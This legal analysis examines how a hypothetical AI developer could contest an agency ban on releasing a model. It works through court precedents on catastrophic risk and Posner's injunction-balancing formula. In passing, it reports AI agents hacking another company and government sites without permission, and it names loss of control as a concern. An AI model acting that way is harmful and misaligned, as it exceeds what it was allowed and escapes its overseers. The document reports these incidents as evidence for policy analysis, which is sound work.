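Neither court had to decide what an AI model could do. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and the Department's complaint was that Anthropic's restrictions would keep the military from using them fully. The agency in D's case would worry instead that M can do too much. The two cases are therefore poor guides to how a judge would handle disputed test scores, but they show why it helps to force the government to support a technical claim early. Michael's memo alleged that Anthropic could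 tamper with deployed models. The allegation sounded serious, but it failed within three weeks because the company filed sworn evidence and the government had none. The government still won in Washington on a different theory, so D should answer every reason the agency gives, not only the weakest.

The D.C. Circuit deferred to the government on national security in a case about military operations during a conflict. A civilian AI office that forbade a commercial release would have a weaker claim to the same deference. The claim would be stronger if the NSA made the finding, or if the threshold concerned cyberattacks on the armed forces.

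D could use Lin's reasoning about retaliation only if it had similar evidence. Suppose D's chief executive had criticized the agency on television and, before the testers finished their work, an official had promised on social media to "deal with" the company. D could then argue that the finding was a pretext for retaliation. That argument would probably fail if the agency had tested every leading model the same way and published its reasons.

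The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about financial harm would apply to D almost unchanged. The judges would probably accept D's unrecoverable losses as irreparable, even without an exact figure, and then ask how much those losses mattered to a company that could still sell all its other models. The agency would look for statements like Amodei's. If D had told investors that the ban on M would barely affect its revenue, or if the publicity had brought customers to its other models, the agency would cite that in its brief.

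The April refusal also shows that a court might not consider D's legal arguments in time. Even if the agency had skipped a required step, a court could follow the D.C. Circuit and refuse a stay because of the danger the agency described, without addressing the merits. D should therefore ask for a fast schedule in the same motion, as Anthropic did. It should also respond to the alleged danger with evidence of what safeguards it would put on M and how quickly it could shut the model off.

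## How courts have treated small chances of very large harm

Since 1971, private groups have asked American judges to stop a nuclear test, a space launch and a particle collider because of a small chance of disaster. Nearly all of them lost, but in those cases the government played down the danger. Judges have been much more receptive when the government itself predicts the disaster. The earlier losses may therefore not help D, because the agency in its case would be the one warning about something that may never happen.

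Most of the challengers relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. NEPA does not forbid dangerous projects, so the challengers had to argue that the agency had not studied the danger properly.

### The Amchitka nuclear test

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a five-megaton nuclear warhead under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Eight environmental groups sued to stop the test. They said it might set off a major earthquake or a tidal wave, or leak radiation into the sea.

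Some of the government's own experts had raised the same concerns in secret. The Commission thought radioactive groundwater would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, warned that it could get there within ten years, at perhaps 100,000 times the permitted concentration. He also wrote that nobody could yet calculate the chance of a tidal wave. The groups did not see his memo until the week of the test. The trial judge had halted their requests for documents in August, and after an appeals court revived the requests, the government claimed executive privilege. Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) suggests that the groups may have lost the case because of the August halt.

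In *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop a nuclear test planned for three days later, though it found a "substantial question" about whether the test was legal. The judges said they could not settle that question by hurrying through several hundred pages of technical documents. The government had told them that an injunction would delay a missile defense system by at least a year, waste at least $118 million and endanger arms talks with the Soviet Union. The judges gave more weight to the claims about security and diplomacy than to the money, though they admitted they "obviously can not appraise" those claims.

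The groups then asked the Supreme Court for an injunction. The Court refused by four votes to three on the day of the test, without giving reasons. Justice Douglas, dissenting, listed the places where the secret memos contradicted the impact statement. Justices Brennan and Marshall would have paused the test so that the Court could decide whether to take the case before the explosion made it moot.

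The explosion caused no great earthquake or tidal wave, though it killed hundreds of sea otters. The government's warning also looks doubtful in hindsight, because a year's delay would probably have done the country little harm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses the following May, and in 1976 the Army shut down the only site it had built, after just months of operation.

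Either view among the Supreme Court justices could hurt D. A judge who followed the D.C. Circuit would let the executive judge a danger that he could not assess himself, and the ban on M would stay in force. A judge who agreed with Brennan and Marshall would want to prevent any irreversible step, here the release of M, until the court had ruled.

### Plutonium in the air and in space

New York State asked a federal court to stop the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing flights of plutonium and similar materials until it published an impact statement. The state feared that a crash could scatter plutonium over a city. In *New York v. NRC* (1977), the Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal. The court required harm that was "actual and imminent," and it found a plane crash that might never happen too remote.

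In 1975 Congress barred the Commission from licensing most air shipments of plutonium until it had certified a container that could survive a crash. Legislators can decide that a small risk is not worth taking, but a judge applying the test for irreparable harm must ask whether the accident is likely before the case ends. A statute restricting dangerous AI models would be the same kind of legislative choice, and the agency in D's case would argue that the judge should respect it.

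A similar dispute arose in 1997 over Cassini, a spacecraft bound for Saturn that made electricity from the heat of about 72 pounds of plutonium. Opponents feared an accident at launch, or two years later when Cassini would fly past Earth to gain speed. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton*, a federal judge in Hawaii refused to delay the launch. NASA had studied both dangers in its impact statements and put the chance of an accidental re-entry during the flyby at less than one in a million. Cassini launched that October and passed Earth safely in 1999.

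NASA's number mattered because it showed that the agency had considered the risk, even though the judge could not check the number independently. D's agency may have no such number. Engineers can estimate the chance of a rocket failure from a long record of past failures, but there is no comparable record of what happens after the release of an AI model that can automate research.

### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

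The challengers won in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. The experiment would have been among the first deliberate releases of genetically engineered organisms. Opponents feared that the bacteria would spread and displace natural ones, which some scientists thought helped rain to form. The D.C. Circuit quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk."

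The National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment with hardly any discussion of whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the experiment until the agency had done a proper assessment, but lifted a broader part that had stopped the agency from approving any other release. The tests went ahead in 1987 without the feared effects.

The judges could decide the case on the ground that the agency had barely considered the possibility of an ecological disaster, without estimating how likely one was. By the same reasoning, Cassini's opponents lost because NASA had studied the danger at length.

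A challenger would find it harder to repeat this success today. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, that a NEPA violation does not create a presumption in favor of an injunction. The reasoning in *Heckler* could still matter if a statute required agency approval before M's release. Opponents could then ask a court to suspend the approval if the agency had granted it without testing an obvious danger.

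### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner of Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva where physicists planned to smash subatomic particles together. They said the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared a "strangelet," a form of matter that might convert the planet into more of itself, and a runaway reaction started by a magnetic monopole. The government submitted a safety review in which a group at CERN, the European organization that built the collider, found "no basis for any concerns." Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, also filed a brief.

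In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a case over the Large Hadron Collider without deciding who was right about the physics. The United States had paid $531 million toward the collider, less than 10 percent of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's governing council. Gillmor concluded that U.S. involvement was not a "major federal action," as Computerworld's *Downed hadron collider faces 21m repairs* reported, so the National Environmental Policy Act did not apply. By the time she ruled, the collider had started up and broken down after nine days.

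The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010, in a short decision that Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces. Wagner had to show a "credible threat of harm" to be allowed to sue, and the judges thought he had shown only a speculative fear. They added that even if the threat was real, "destruction of the earth" would not be the fault of the U.S. government, which did not control CERN. High-energy collisions had already begun in March.

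Law professor Eric Johnson thought the courts had avoided a problem that would return. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he calls the suit "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction" and lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that could produce the next one. He points out that a judge cannot easily find a neutral expert, because particle physicists may depend on the field for their careers and anyone who believes the warning has an obvious interest in stopping the machine.

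He proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion instead of redoing the physics. They would look for weak theory, scientific mistakes, a tendency to overlook problems, and bias. This would suit a dispute about M because a judge could apply it to both sides. D's engineers have a financial interest in a low score. The agency's testers do not, but they may worry more about missing a danger than about restricting a safe model. The judge could ask whether anyone without a stake had repeated the tests, and whether the same testers' earlier predictions had come true. The answers would help show which side's estimate was more reliable, though they would not give the judge a probability of disaster.

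### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government was the party warning of disaster. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had worked from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of data on nuclear weapons, and senior officials swore that publication would help other countries build the bomb.

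Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with a large industrial base could use it. But he thought it might still help such a country build a bomb faster. He weighed the serious damage to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine against the risk that wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He granted the injunction, although the Constitution makes orders against publication exceptionally hard to obtain.

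The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. Even if the information was as dangerous as officials had said, the injunction only delayed its spread.

Warren's reasoning is the closest precedent for the argument D's agency would make. It is also the easiest to misuse, because almost any restriction looks reasonable when the feared harm is the end of the world. Warren, though, had a specific article to consider and sworn evidence about how a country might use it. A judge should want the same detail about M, including who would misuse it and what it would add beyond the models people can already buy.

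### Why the government's predictions count for more

*Winter*, the 2008 decision that set out the modern test for a preliminary injunction, involved both an environmental danger and a military one. The Navy was using powerful sonar off Southern California to practice finding quiet submarines. Environmental groups said the sound could deafen whales and dolphins or drive them ashore. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal, although its own assessment predicted hundreds of injuries. A district judge let the exercises continue on several conditions. The Navy objected to two of them, which required it to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the power in certain water conditions.

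The Supreme Court removed those two conditions. It accepted for the sake of argument that the whales would suffer irreparable harm, but thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it, because an inadequately trained force could put the fleet at risk. The Navy was also relying on a small chance of a very large loss. The Court accepted the sworn predictions of senior officers and did not require the Navy to show that an enemy submarine was likely to attack, or that the conditions would probably cause the loss of a ship.

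| Dispute | Who warned of the disaster | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Amchitka test, 1971 | Environmental groups | Government |
| Plutonium flights, 1977 | New York State | Government |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Government | Government |
| Engineered bacteria, 1985 | Opponents of the experiment | Opponents |
| Cassini, 1997 | Opponents of the launch | Government |
| Navy sonar, 2008 | Both sides, about different harms | Government |
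| Hadron Collider, 2008 and 2010 | Two private individuals | Government |

The burden of proof is part of the explanation. A party seeking interim relief must show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm, but its opponent does not have to prove its own harm to the same standard. The government also speaks for the public interest, and judges defer to its predictions on subjects Congress has assigned to it. All of this would favor the agency in a dispute over M. D would have to document its lost sales customer by customer, while an official could describe in a sworn statement what might happen if a hostile group used M.

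The advantage agencies have over private plaintiffs is partly justified. If private plaintiffs could stop a project by describing a terrible enough outcome, one person with an unusual theory could have halted the collider. An agency has staff who study the danger, and it answers to elected officials. But those reasons apply only if the agency has studied the danger, and even then it may leave out inconvenient information, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

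The burden would shift to the agency if D won a stay and the agency asked a higher court to suspend it.

### When judges reject the government's warning

The government lost the best-known case of this kind. In June 1971 it asked the Supreme Court to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, arguing that publication would endanger national security. The Court refused, six to three. Justice Stewart accepted that some of the documents should probably stay secret, but he could not say that publishing them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, also defended the Amchitka test before the same Court five months later and won. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from the publication of the Papers.

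Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco was similarly doubtful in 2020, when the government tried to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, because of the risk of spying. She found "considerable" evidence that Chinese technology in general threatened national security, but only "modest" evidence about WeChat. She also noted that the government could have taken smaller steps, such as keeping the app off official devices, and she granted a preliminary injunction. President Biden withdrew the ban the following year.

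Her distinction helps D. The agency could easily collect evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, but D could insist on evidence about M and about the months before judgment. D could also ask why the agency had not tried something less drastic than a ban.

Trial judges also found little support for the government's warnings about Xiaomi and, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported, about Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit later saw a real risk in Anthropic's case, so another court might find the same warning more convincing.

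D would not have to prove that the warning was false. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stay a federal rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly, because the agency had probably exceeded its powers. The government estimated that the rule would save over 6,500 lives in six months, and the employers said it would cost them billions of dollars that they could never recover. The Court said of these competing harms, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs." On the same day, it voted five to four to let the government require vaccination of staff at hospitals that took federal health funding, because it thought the statute allowed that.

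*OSHA* is probably D's best answer to *Progressive*. The Court did not dispute the government's estimate but still granted a stay to companies with unrecoverable costs. The justices evidently cared more about what Congress had authorized than about the size of the danger. The precedent would help most if an agency had restricted M under an old statute written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. It would help much less under a new statute that expressly let the agency stop the release of dangerous models.

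### Whether a pause always harms the government

The government often argues that a court harms it simply by blocking its policy, whatever the facts of the case. The argument goes back to a 1977 opinion that Justice Rehnquist issued alone. Chief Justice Roberts repeated it in *Maryland v. King* (2012), when he let Maryland keep collecting DNA from people arrested for serious crimes. He wrote that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from carrying out a statute enacted by its people's representatives. He also relied on the practical harm of police losing a way to identify offenders.

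The Supreme Court extended the idea to the federal executive in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). The case was about injunctions that protected people who had not sued. The Court held that these probably exceeded the powers Congress had given judges, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). The majority thought such an injunction harmed the government by improperly intruding on another branch. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that an order cannot harm the government by stopping it from doing something plainly unconstitutional. The majority answered that the harm came from the injunctions' excessive reach, whatever the merits of the policy.

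Lower courts have often taken a view like Sotomayor's. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *League of Women Voters v. Newby* (2016) that there is generally "no public interest in the perpetuation of unlawful agency action." *Nken* supports both sides, because the Supreme Court said the public has an interest in carrying out deportation orders promptly but also in not deporting people wrongfully.

Each side assumes in its argument that it will win. The public loses something when a court suspends the finding about M if the finding is lawful, but loses little if it is unlawful, at least as far as the rule of law is concerned. Since the judge does not yet know which is true, neither argument adds much to the judge's estimate of who is likely to win.

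The agency could still use *King* to claim some harm without any evidence about M. D should reply that *King* involved a state legislature's choice, while the finding about M is one decision by officials who might have misapplied the statute. D should add that the government can make the same claim in every case. If the claim were enough, nobody could win interim relief against a federal agency, and section 705 would have no purpose. It has not been enough in practice. In 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the injunctions protecting Lisa Cook's job and blocking the Postal Service's election rule.

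But D cannot use *Newby* to dismiss the danger from M, because a model can be dangerous even if the finding about it is unlawful. If the agency skipped public comment but M really can help people build a weapon, releasing M would still hurt the public.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

Four nonprofits are now making the same kind of claim about AI that Sancho and Wagner made about the collider. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes the grounds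 as the risk of cyberattacks and of catastrophe.

The main legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- building AI that repeatedly improves itself
- trying to create AI that is as generally capable as humans, or more so
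- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

The groups also say the companies are creating a public nuisance. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may survive. The groups also avoid two of the problems in the collider case, because they sued the companies that control the technology and did so in state court, where the federal rules on who may sue do not apply.

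Plaintiffs will have more trouble connecting the harm to the order they want. Evidence that an AI system hacked a company could support an order about testing, supervision or internet access. It would not obviously justify stopping all new models at five companies, which would also block safer models and leave every other developer free to continue. A judge might also think a legislature should make a decision this large.

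Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a narrower request on September 28, when he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. A state does not face the same doubts as a private group about whether it may speak for the public, and a judge could grant Florida's request without stopping all AI development. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause may weaken Florida's claim that it needs an urgent order, though OpenAI could end it at any time.

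Either case could affect D indirectly. If a state judge found that advanced models pose a serious and immediate danger, D's agency would cite the ruling. If the judge called the danger speculative, D would cite the ruling, but the agency could reply that private plaintiffs have always had to prove more than the government does.

### Evidence about AI that a court could use now

Sancho and Wagner had only a theory, because no collider had ever damaged anything outside its own tunnel. AI systems have already caused harm outside the laboratory. Swenson writes that in July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. Florida's motion also cites an attack on the code-sharing service RubyGems, attempts to hack U.S. government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal.

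These incidents would help the agency show that loss of control is more than speculative. They would be most persuasive if M was built like the systems involved, or if D had recorded similar behavior in its own tests. They show that an agent can break into computers without permission, but a judge should give them little weight in deciding whether M could help someone make a biological weapon or how much it would speed up AI research.

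The agency would also quote the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly." Florida uses such remarks in its motion, saying that OpenAI and its chief executive "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." A company would struggle to dismiss a danger as absurd if its own chief executive had described it. But Amodei was giving an opinion about the future of AI in general, not about what one model would do in four months. D's internal test results and published risk reports would be far better evidence, because they would be about M.

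An official test of M would be better still. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, measure what models can do with some safeguards removed, for example by asking them to break into a simulated company network. A judge could give the testers' report substantial weight if they had no financial interest in the result and described their method well enough for D to respond. The judge would also need to know how closely the test resembled real conditions, because a model that breaks into an undefended network might fail against one that people were monitoring. A test without safeguards also doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use the model's abilities once D has restored those safeguards.

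D may not be able to see the American tests. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued federal agencies for details of the government's framework for evaluating AI models, and that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluations must remain secret. A judge can read classified results in private, but D's experts could not then point out mistakes in them. The government may also withhold the most informative documents until it is too late to use them, as the Amchitka case shows. D should ask for the test logs in its first filing and propose that the judge let a few of D's lawyers and experts with security clearances see them.

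If the logs stay secret, D can ask the judge to give the agency's conclusions less weight. The D.C. Circuit's deference in 1971 suggests the judge may well refuse, so D should also have outsiders test its safeguards.

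## Comparing the cost of a wrong stay with the cost of a wrong refusal

A judge who rules on D's motion before the end of the case can make two mistakes. The judge might refuse a stay and later find the ban on M unlawful, after D has already lost $2 billion, or grant a stay and later uphold the ban, after M has spent four months on the market. A formula from a 1986 dispute over surgical staplers compares the two risks. Judges rarely put numbers into it, but it helps show which facts matter most in a case like D's.

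### A formula for choosing between two mistakes

Hospital Products, a maker of reusable surgical staplers, tried in June 1985 to drop its American distributor. The distributor sued for breach of contract and won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract in force until trial. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the injunction in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. Posner (1986), writing for the court, reasoned that a judge who has to act on an incomplete record may well be wrong, and should therefore choose whatever will "minimize the costs of being mistaken."

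The idea was not new. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, credits it to a 1978 article by John Leubsdorf, *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*. Posner's contribution was to write it as algebra. For D's motion, the rule would be:

Grant the stay if P × Hd > (1 − P) × Hp

P is the chance that D wins the case. Hd is the loss that D can never recover if the judge refuses the stay, and Hp is the public's loss if the judge grants it. (In Posner's formula, p and d stand for plaintiff and defendant, so Hp is the plaintiff's harm.) The left side multiplies the harm from a wrong refusal by the chance that refusing is wrong. The right side does the same for a wrong stay. Harm that the court can repair at the end of the case does not count on either side.

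Posner explained that if the two harms are equal, the plaintiff should get the injunction whenever its chance of winning is better than 50 percent. If the public stood to lose three times as much as D, D would need a chance of more than 75 percent. Harm to people outside the case also counts, on whichever side it belongs. That is essential in D's case, because the agency itself would lose little from M's release and nearly all of Hp would fall on people who are not in court.

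Hp is an expected loss, the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the added chance that the stay will lead to one. The stay adds little danger if customers can already buy a rival model that does almost everything M does. But if D would publish M's weights, the stay adds danger that lasts long after the four months, and Hp includes all of it.

### Developer D's figures

Suppose the judge gives D a 30 percent chance of winning. The expected cost of refusing the stay is 0.3 × $2 billion, or $0.6 billion. Dividing that by 0.7, the chance that D loses, gives a break-even value for Hp of about $0.86 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the public's expected loss reaches that value when the added chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,170. The judge should refuse the stay if the added chance is higher than that and grant it if the chance is lower.

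The next table shows how the break-even point moves with D's chance of winning and the size of the catastrophe.

| D's chance of winning | Break-even Hp | Chance of a $100 billion catastrophe | Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.22 billion | 1 in 450 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 30% | $0.86 billion | 1 in 117 | 1 in 1,170 | 1 in 11,700 |
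| 50% | $2 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 70% | $4.7 billion | 1 in 21 | 1 in 214 | 1 in 2,140 |
| 90% | $18 billion | 1 in 6 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 560 |

D gains more from a strong legal argument than from a bigger estimate of its losses. Doubling Hd to $4 billion doubles the maximum danger at which the formula allows a stay, while raising P from 30 to 90 percent multiplies it by 21.

The upper rows of the table matter mainly where judges still use a sliding scale. Elsewhere, if D had a 30 percent chance of winning the case, its request would fail before the judge compared any harms. The Seventh Circuit, Posner's court, said in *Illinois Republican Party v. Pritzker* (2020) that an applicant needs a strong showing but does not have to prove that it is more likely than not to win.

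### When an unlawful finding is right about the danger

The formula counts the public's loss only if D loses the case. The reason, as Bray (2026) explains in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, is that if the plaintiff wins, the injunction may have burdened the defendant no more than obeying the law would have. That makes sense for the stapler company, because if its contract was still in force, the injunction only made the company do what it had promised.

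It makes much less sense for M, which could be dangerous even if the finding was unlawful. If the court vacated the finding because the agency had hidden its test results from D, the ruling would not undo a disaster that a customer had caused during the stay.

If the public's expected loss counts regardless of the legal outcome, the (1 − P) drops out and the judge should grant the stay only if P × Hd exceeds Hp. With the same figures, the break-even value of Hp falls from $0.86 billion to $0.6 billion, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 1,670. The difference is modest when P is 30 percent but grows as D's case gets stronger. At 90 percent, Posner's version allows a stay with an expected public loss of up to $18 billion, compared with $1.8 billion under the corrected version. The flaw is therefore most serious when D has an excellent procedural argument, which is the kind most likely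 to win at this stage.

The right answer usually lies between the two versions, because D might also win by showing that M is less capable than the agency thought. Suppose D's 30 percent is made up of a 20 percent chance of winning on procedure and a 10 percent chance of proving that M is harmless. The danger then counts in 90 percent of cases, and the break-even chance is 1 in 1,500. The judge should therefore consider why D might win as well as how likely D is to win.

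D can reply that Congress has already weighed this danger. If the statute requires the agency to hear the developer before restricting a model, Congress accepted whatever risk arises during the hearing. This is a good reply unless the statute also lets the agency act first in an emergency.

The agency can use the same reasoning to reduce the estimate of D's loss. If it had spent two weeks hearing D and then imposed the same ban, D would still have lost most of its sales. The legal error cost D only those two weeks, worth a little over $0.2 billion. D would correctly answer that nobody knows what the agency would have decided after hearing D, but this answer is more convincing if D can point to the evidence it would have presented.

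### Whether invented numbers can decide anything

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, complained that the majority never gave a value to any of its variables, and he doubted that anyone could. Posner largely agreed. He wrote that the factors are usually hard to measure and that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" but was meant to show how the familiar factors fit together.

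Posner later estimated whether an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, was worth running despite the risk of catastrophe, and Johnson used his figures to show how little such calculations can prove. Posner valued the accelerator's research at $2.1 billion over ten years and its costs at $1.7 billion. He then assumed a yearly 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster costing $500 trillion, which added an expected loss of $500 million over the decade and put total costs $100 million above the benefits. Johnson changed two of the guesses, valuing the research at $350 million a year instead of $250 million and a human life at $35,000 instead of $50,000. With those changes, the benefits exceeded the costs by $1.1 billion.

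The $1 trillion in D's case depends on a similar choice. Economists have estimated the value of a life at $5 million from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. The $1 trillion represents 200,000 deaths at that value and 20 million at Posner's $50,000.

This objection defeats any claim that the formula is precise, but a judge can still use it by working backward from the break-even point. The judge only needs to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is clearly above or below 1 in 1,170. If the agency's evidence suggests 1 in 50 and even D's experts say 1 in 500, a developer with a 30 percent chance of winning its case should be refused a stay on either side's figures. If the evidence supports anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the formula gives no answer, and the judge will have to decide on some other ground. Bray quotes a similar view from the remedies scholar Douglas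 Laycock, who thought the formula helped show how the factors relate but was misleading because it treated each as a single number. Laycock would have judges use terms such as a strong, weak or wholly uncertain case, and severe harm, some harm or none.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The formula also gives strange results when the possible loss is large enough. If the agency says that M could end human life and the judge uses Posner's $500 trillion, the break-even chance is 1 in 583,000 for a developer with a 30 percent chance of winning, and still only about 1 in 28,000 for one with a 90 percent chance. Johnson shows that if the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs everything else while a chance of exactly zero has no weight, though a scientist might describe both as no significant risk.

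A judge can avoid such results by requiring evidence for each step between M's release and the disaster before giving the disaster any weight. The judge should also consider equally remote dangers of withholding M. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that M helps someone start a pandemic, there may be a similar chance that it helps scientists stop one. Without evidence that one is more likely than the other, neither possibility should decide the motion.

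It would be wrong, though, to ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts a 1946 case in which a coal company planned to remove the coal pillars holding up the roof of its mine. A railroad whose tracks ran overhead feared a derailment. The court stopped the company, even while supposing that "the odds are against" a derailment. Only a few steps led from a missing pillar to a wrecked train, and a judge could understand all of them. The agency's case against M would be most persuasive if the agency explained the danger as concretely.

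### When the harms are as uncertain as the law

Judges compare harms because they may be wrong about who will win. *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (Lichtman 2002) points out that they are usually just as unsure about the harms. The problem is worse for M. D might prove its losses to within a factor of two, but sensible estimates of the danger could differ by a factor of a thousand, so the decision would depend almost entirely on which estimate of the danger the judge used.

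In his 2007 article, Lichtman recommended that courts concentrate on the merits, which they are best equipped to judge. Bray would instead have courts ask only whether the plaintiff has raised a serious question, and then focus on irreparable harm. He thinks early predictions about the merits are error-prone, and that judges tend to stick to them once they have announced them.

Which of them is right about D depends on D's argument. Bray accepts that errors matter less when the legal question is familiar and needs little new evidence. If D argues that the agency skipped a step the statute plainly requires, the judge can be fairly confident about the merits and should give them more weight, as Lichtman suggests. If the dispute is over how many attempts the testers should have allowed M, the judge knows no more about the merits than about the danger.

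### Gains and benefits the formula can miss

Lichtman also argues that the formula counts the loss from each mistake but leaves out the gain to the party that wrongly wins. If the judge wrongly grants a stay, D will have earned $2 billion from a model it had no right to sell, and it will probably keep the money. With that gain added to the right side of the formula, a D with a 30 percent chance of winning its case would be refused a stay even if M were harmless, because $0.6 billion is less than 0.7 × $2 billion, or $1.4 billion. D would need a better than even chance of winning to get a stay, even before the judge considered the danger.

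Lichtman counts such gains because they distort incentives. If a few months' stay is worth $2 billion, a developer has good reason to challenge a lawful finding that it expects a court to uphold. But D's customers would presumably get something useful for their money, so its gain is not a pure loss to society. Counting the full $2 billion against D therefore seems too harsh.

Refusing a stay can also harm the public. Suppose software companies would have used M to find and repair security flaws, and four months without it would lead to $1 billion in damage from attacks. Under Posner's approach, that damage is added to D's $2 billion on the left side. If D has a 30 percent chance of winning, the break-even value rises from $0.86 billion to $1.29 billion, or a chance of about 1 in 780. Delaying research that uses M to make other AI systems safer could also harm the public. D would need to prove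 such benefits as carefully as its lost sales, and the agency could answer that D can help security teams without selling M to everyone.

### Whether judges should be weighing at all

Brooks (2023) objects that weighing the harms invites judges to replace the law with their own view of efficiency. The agency could make the same objection. If Congress forbade the release of any model above a threshold, it would be odd for a judge to permit a release because the sales were worth the risk. The objection is weaker when the parties disagree about whether M is above the threshold, since Congress did not decide that.

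Brooks points out that the court can reconsider an interim decision later. He thinks the judge should consider both the merits and "option value," meaning how free each choice leaves the court to change its decision. For M, this makes the form of release more important than any estimate of the danger, because the judge could still stop D from selling access through its own servers but could not recall published weights.

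Courts have adopted Posner's reasoning more readily than his formula. The formula requires an estimate of the applicant's chance of winning, but the D.C. Circuit weighed the harms without one when it refused Anthropic a stay. However, the judges thought the legal questions novel and difficult, which suggests a chance near 50 percent. At 50 percent, the formula also depends only on which harm is greater.

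### Orders that make both mistakes less costly

A judge does not have to choose between a full stay and none. Suppose an unrestricted release of M would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe over the four months. Suppose also that selling M only to vetted customers, through D's own servers, would save $1.5 billion of D's $2 billion and cut the danger to a tenth. With a 30 percent case, the expected costs would be:

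| Order | Cost of D's lost sales | Cost of the danger, counted only if D loses | Total | Total if the danger counts whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the stay | $0.60 billion | $0 | $0.60 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Grant a full stay | $0 | $0.70 billion | $0.70 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Grant a limited stay | $0.15 billion | $0.07 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.25 billion |

The figures are made up, but the limited stay would still be the best of the three if the restrictions removed only two-thirds of the danger. It would no longer be the best if vetted customers were the most likely to misuse M, or if the main danger was that M would escape D's control.

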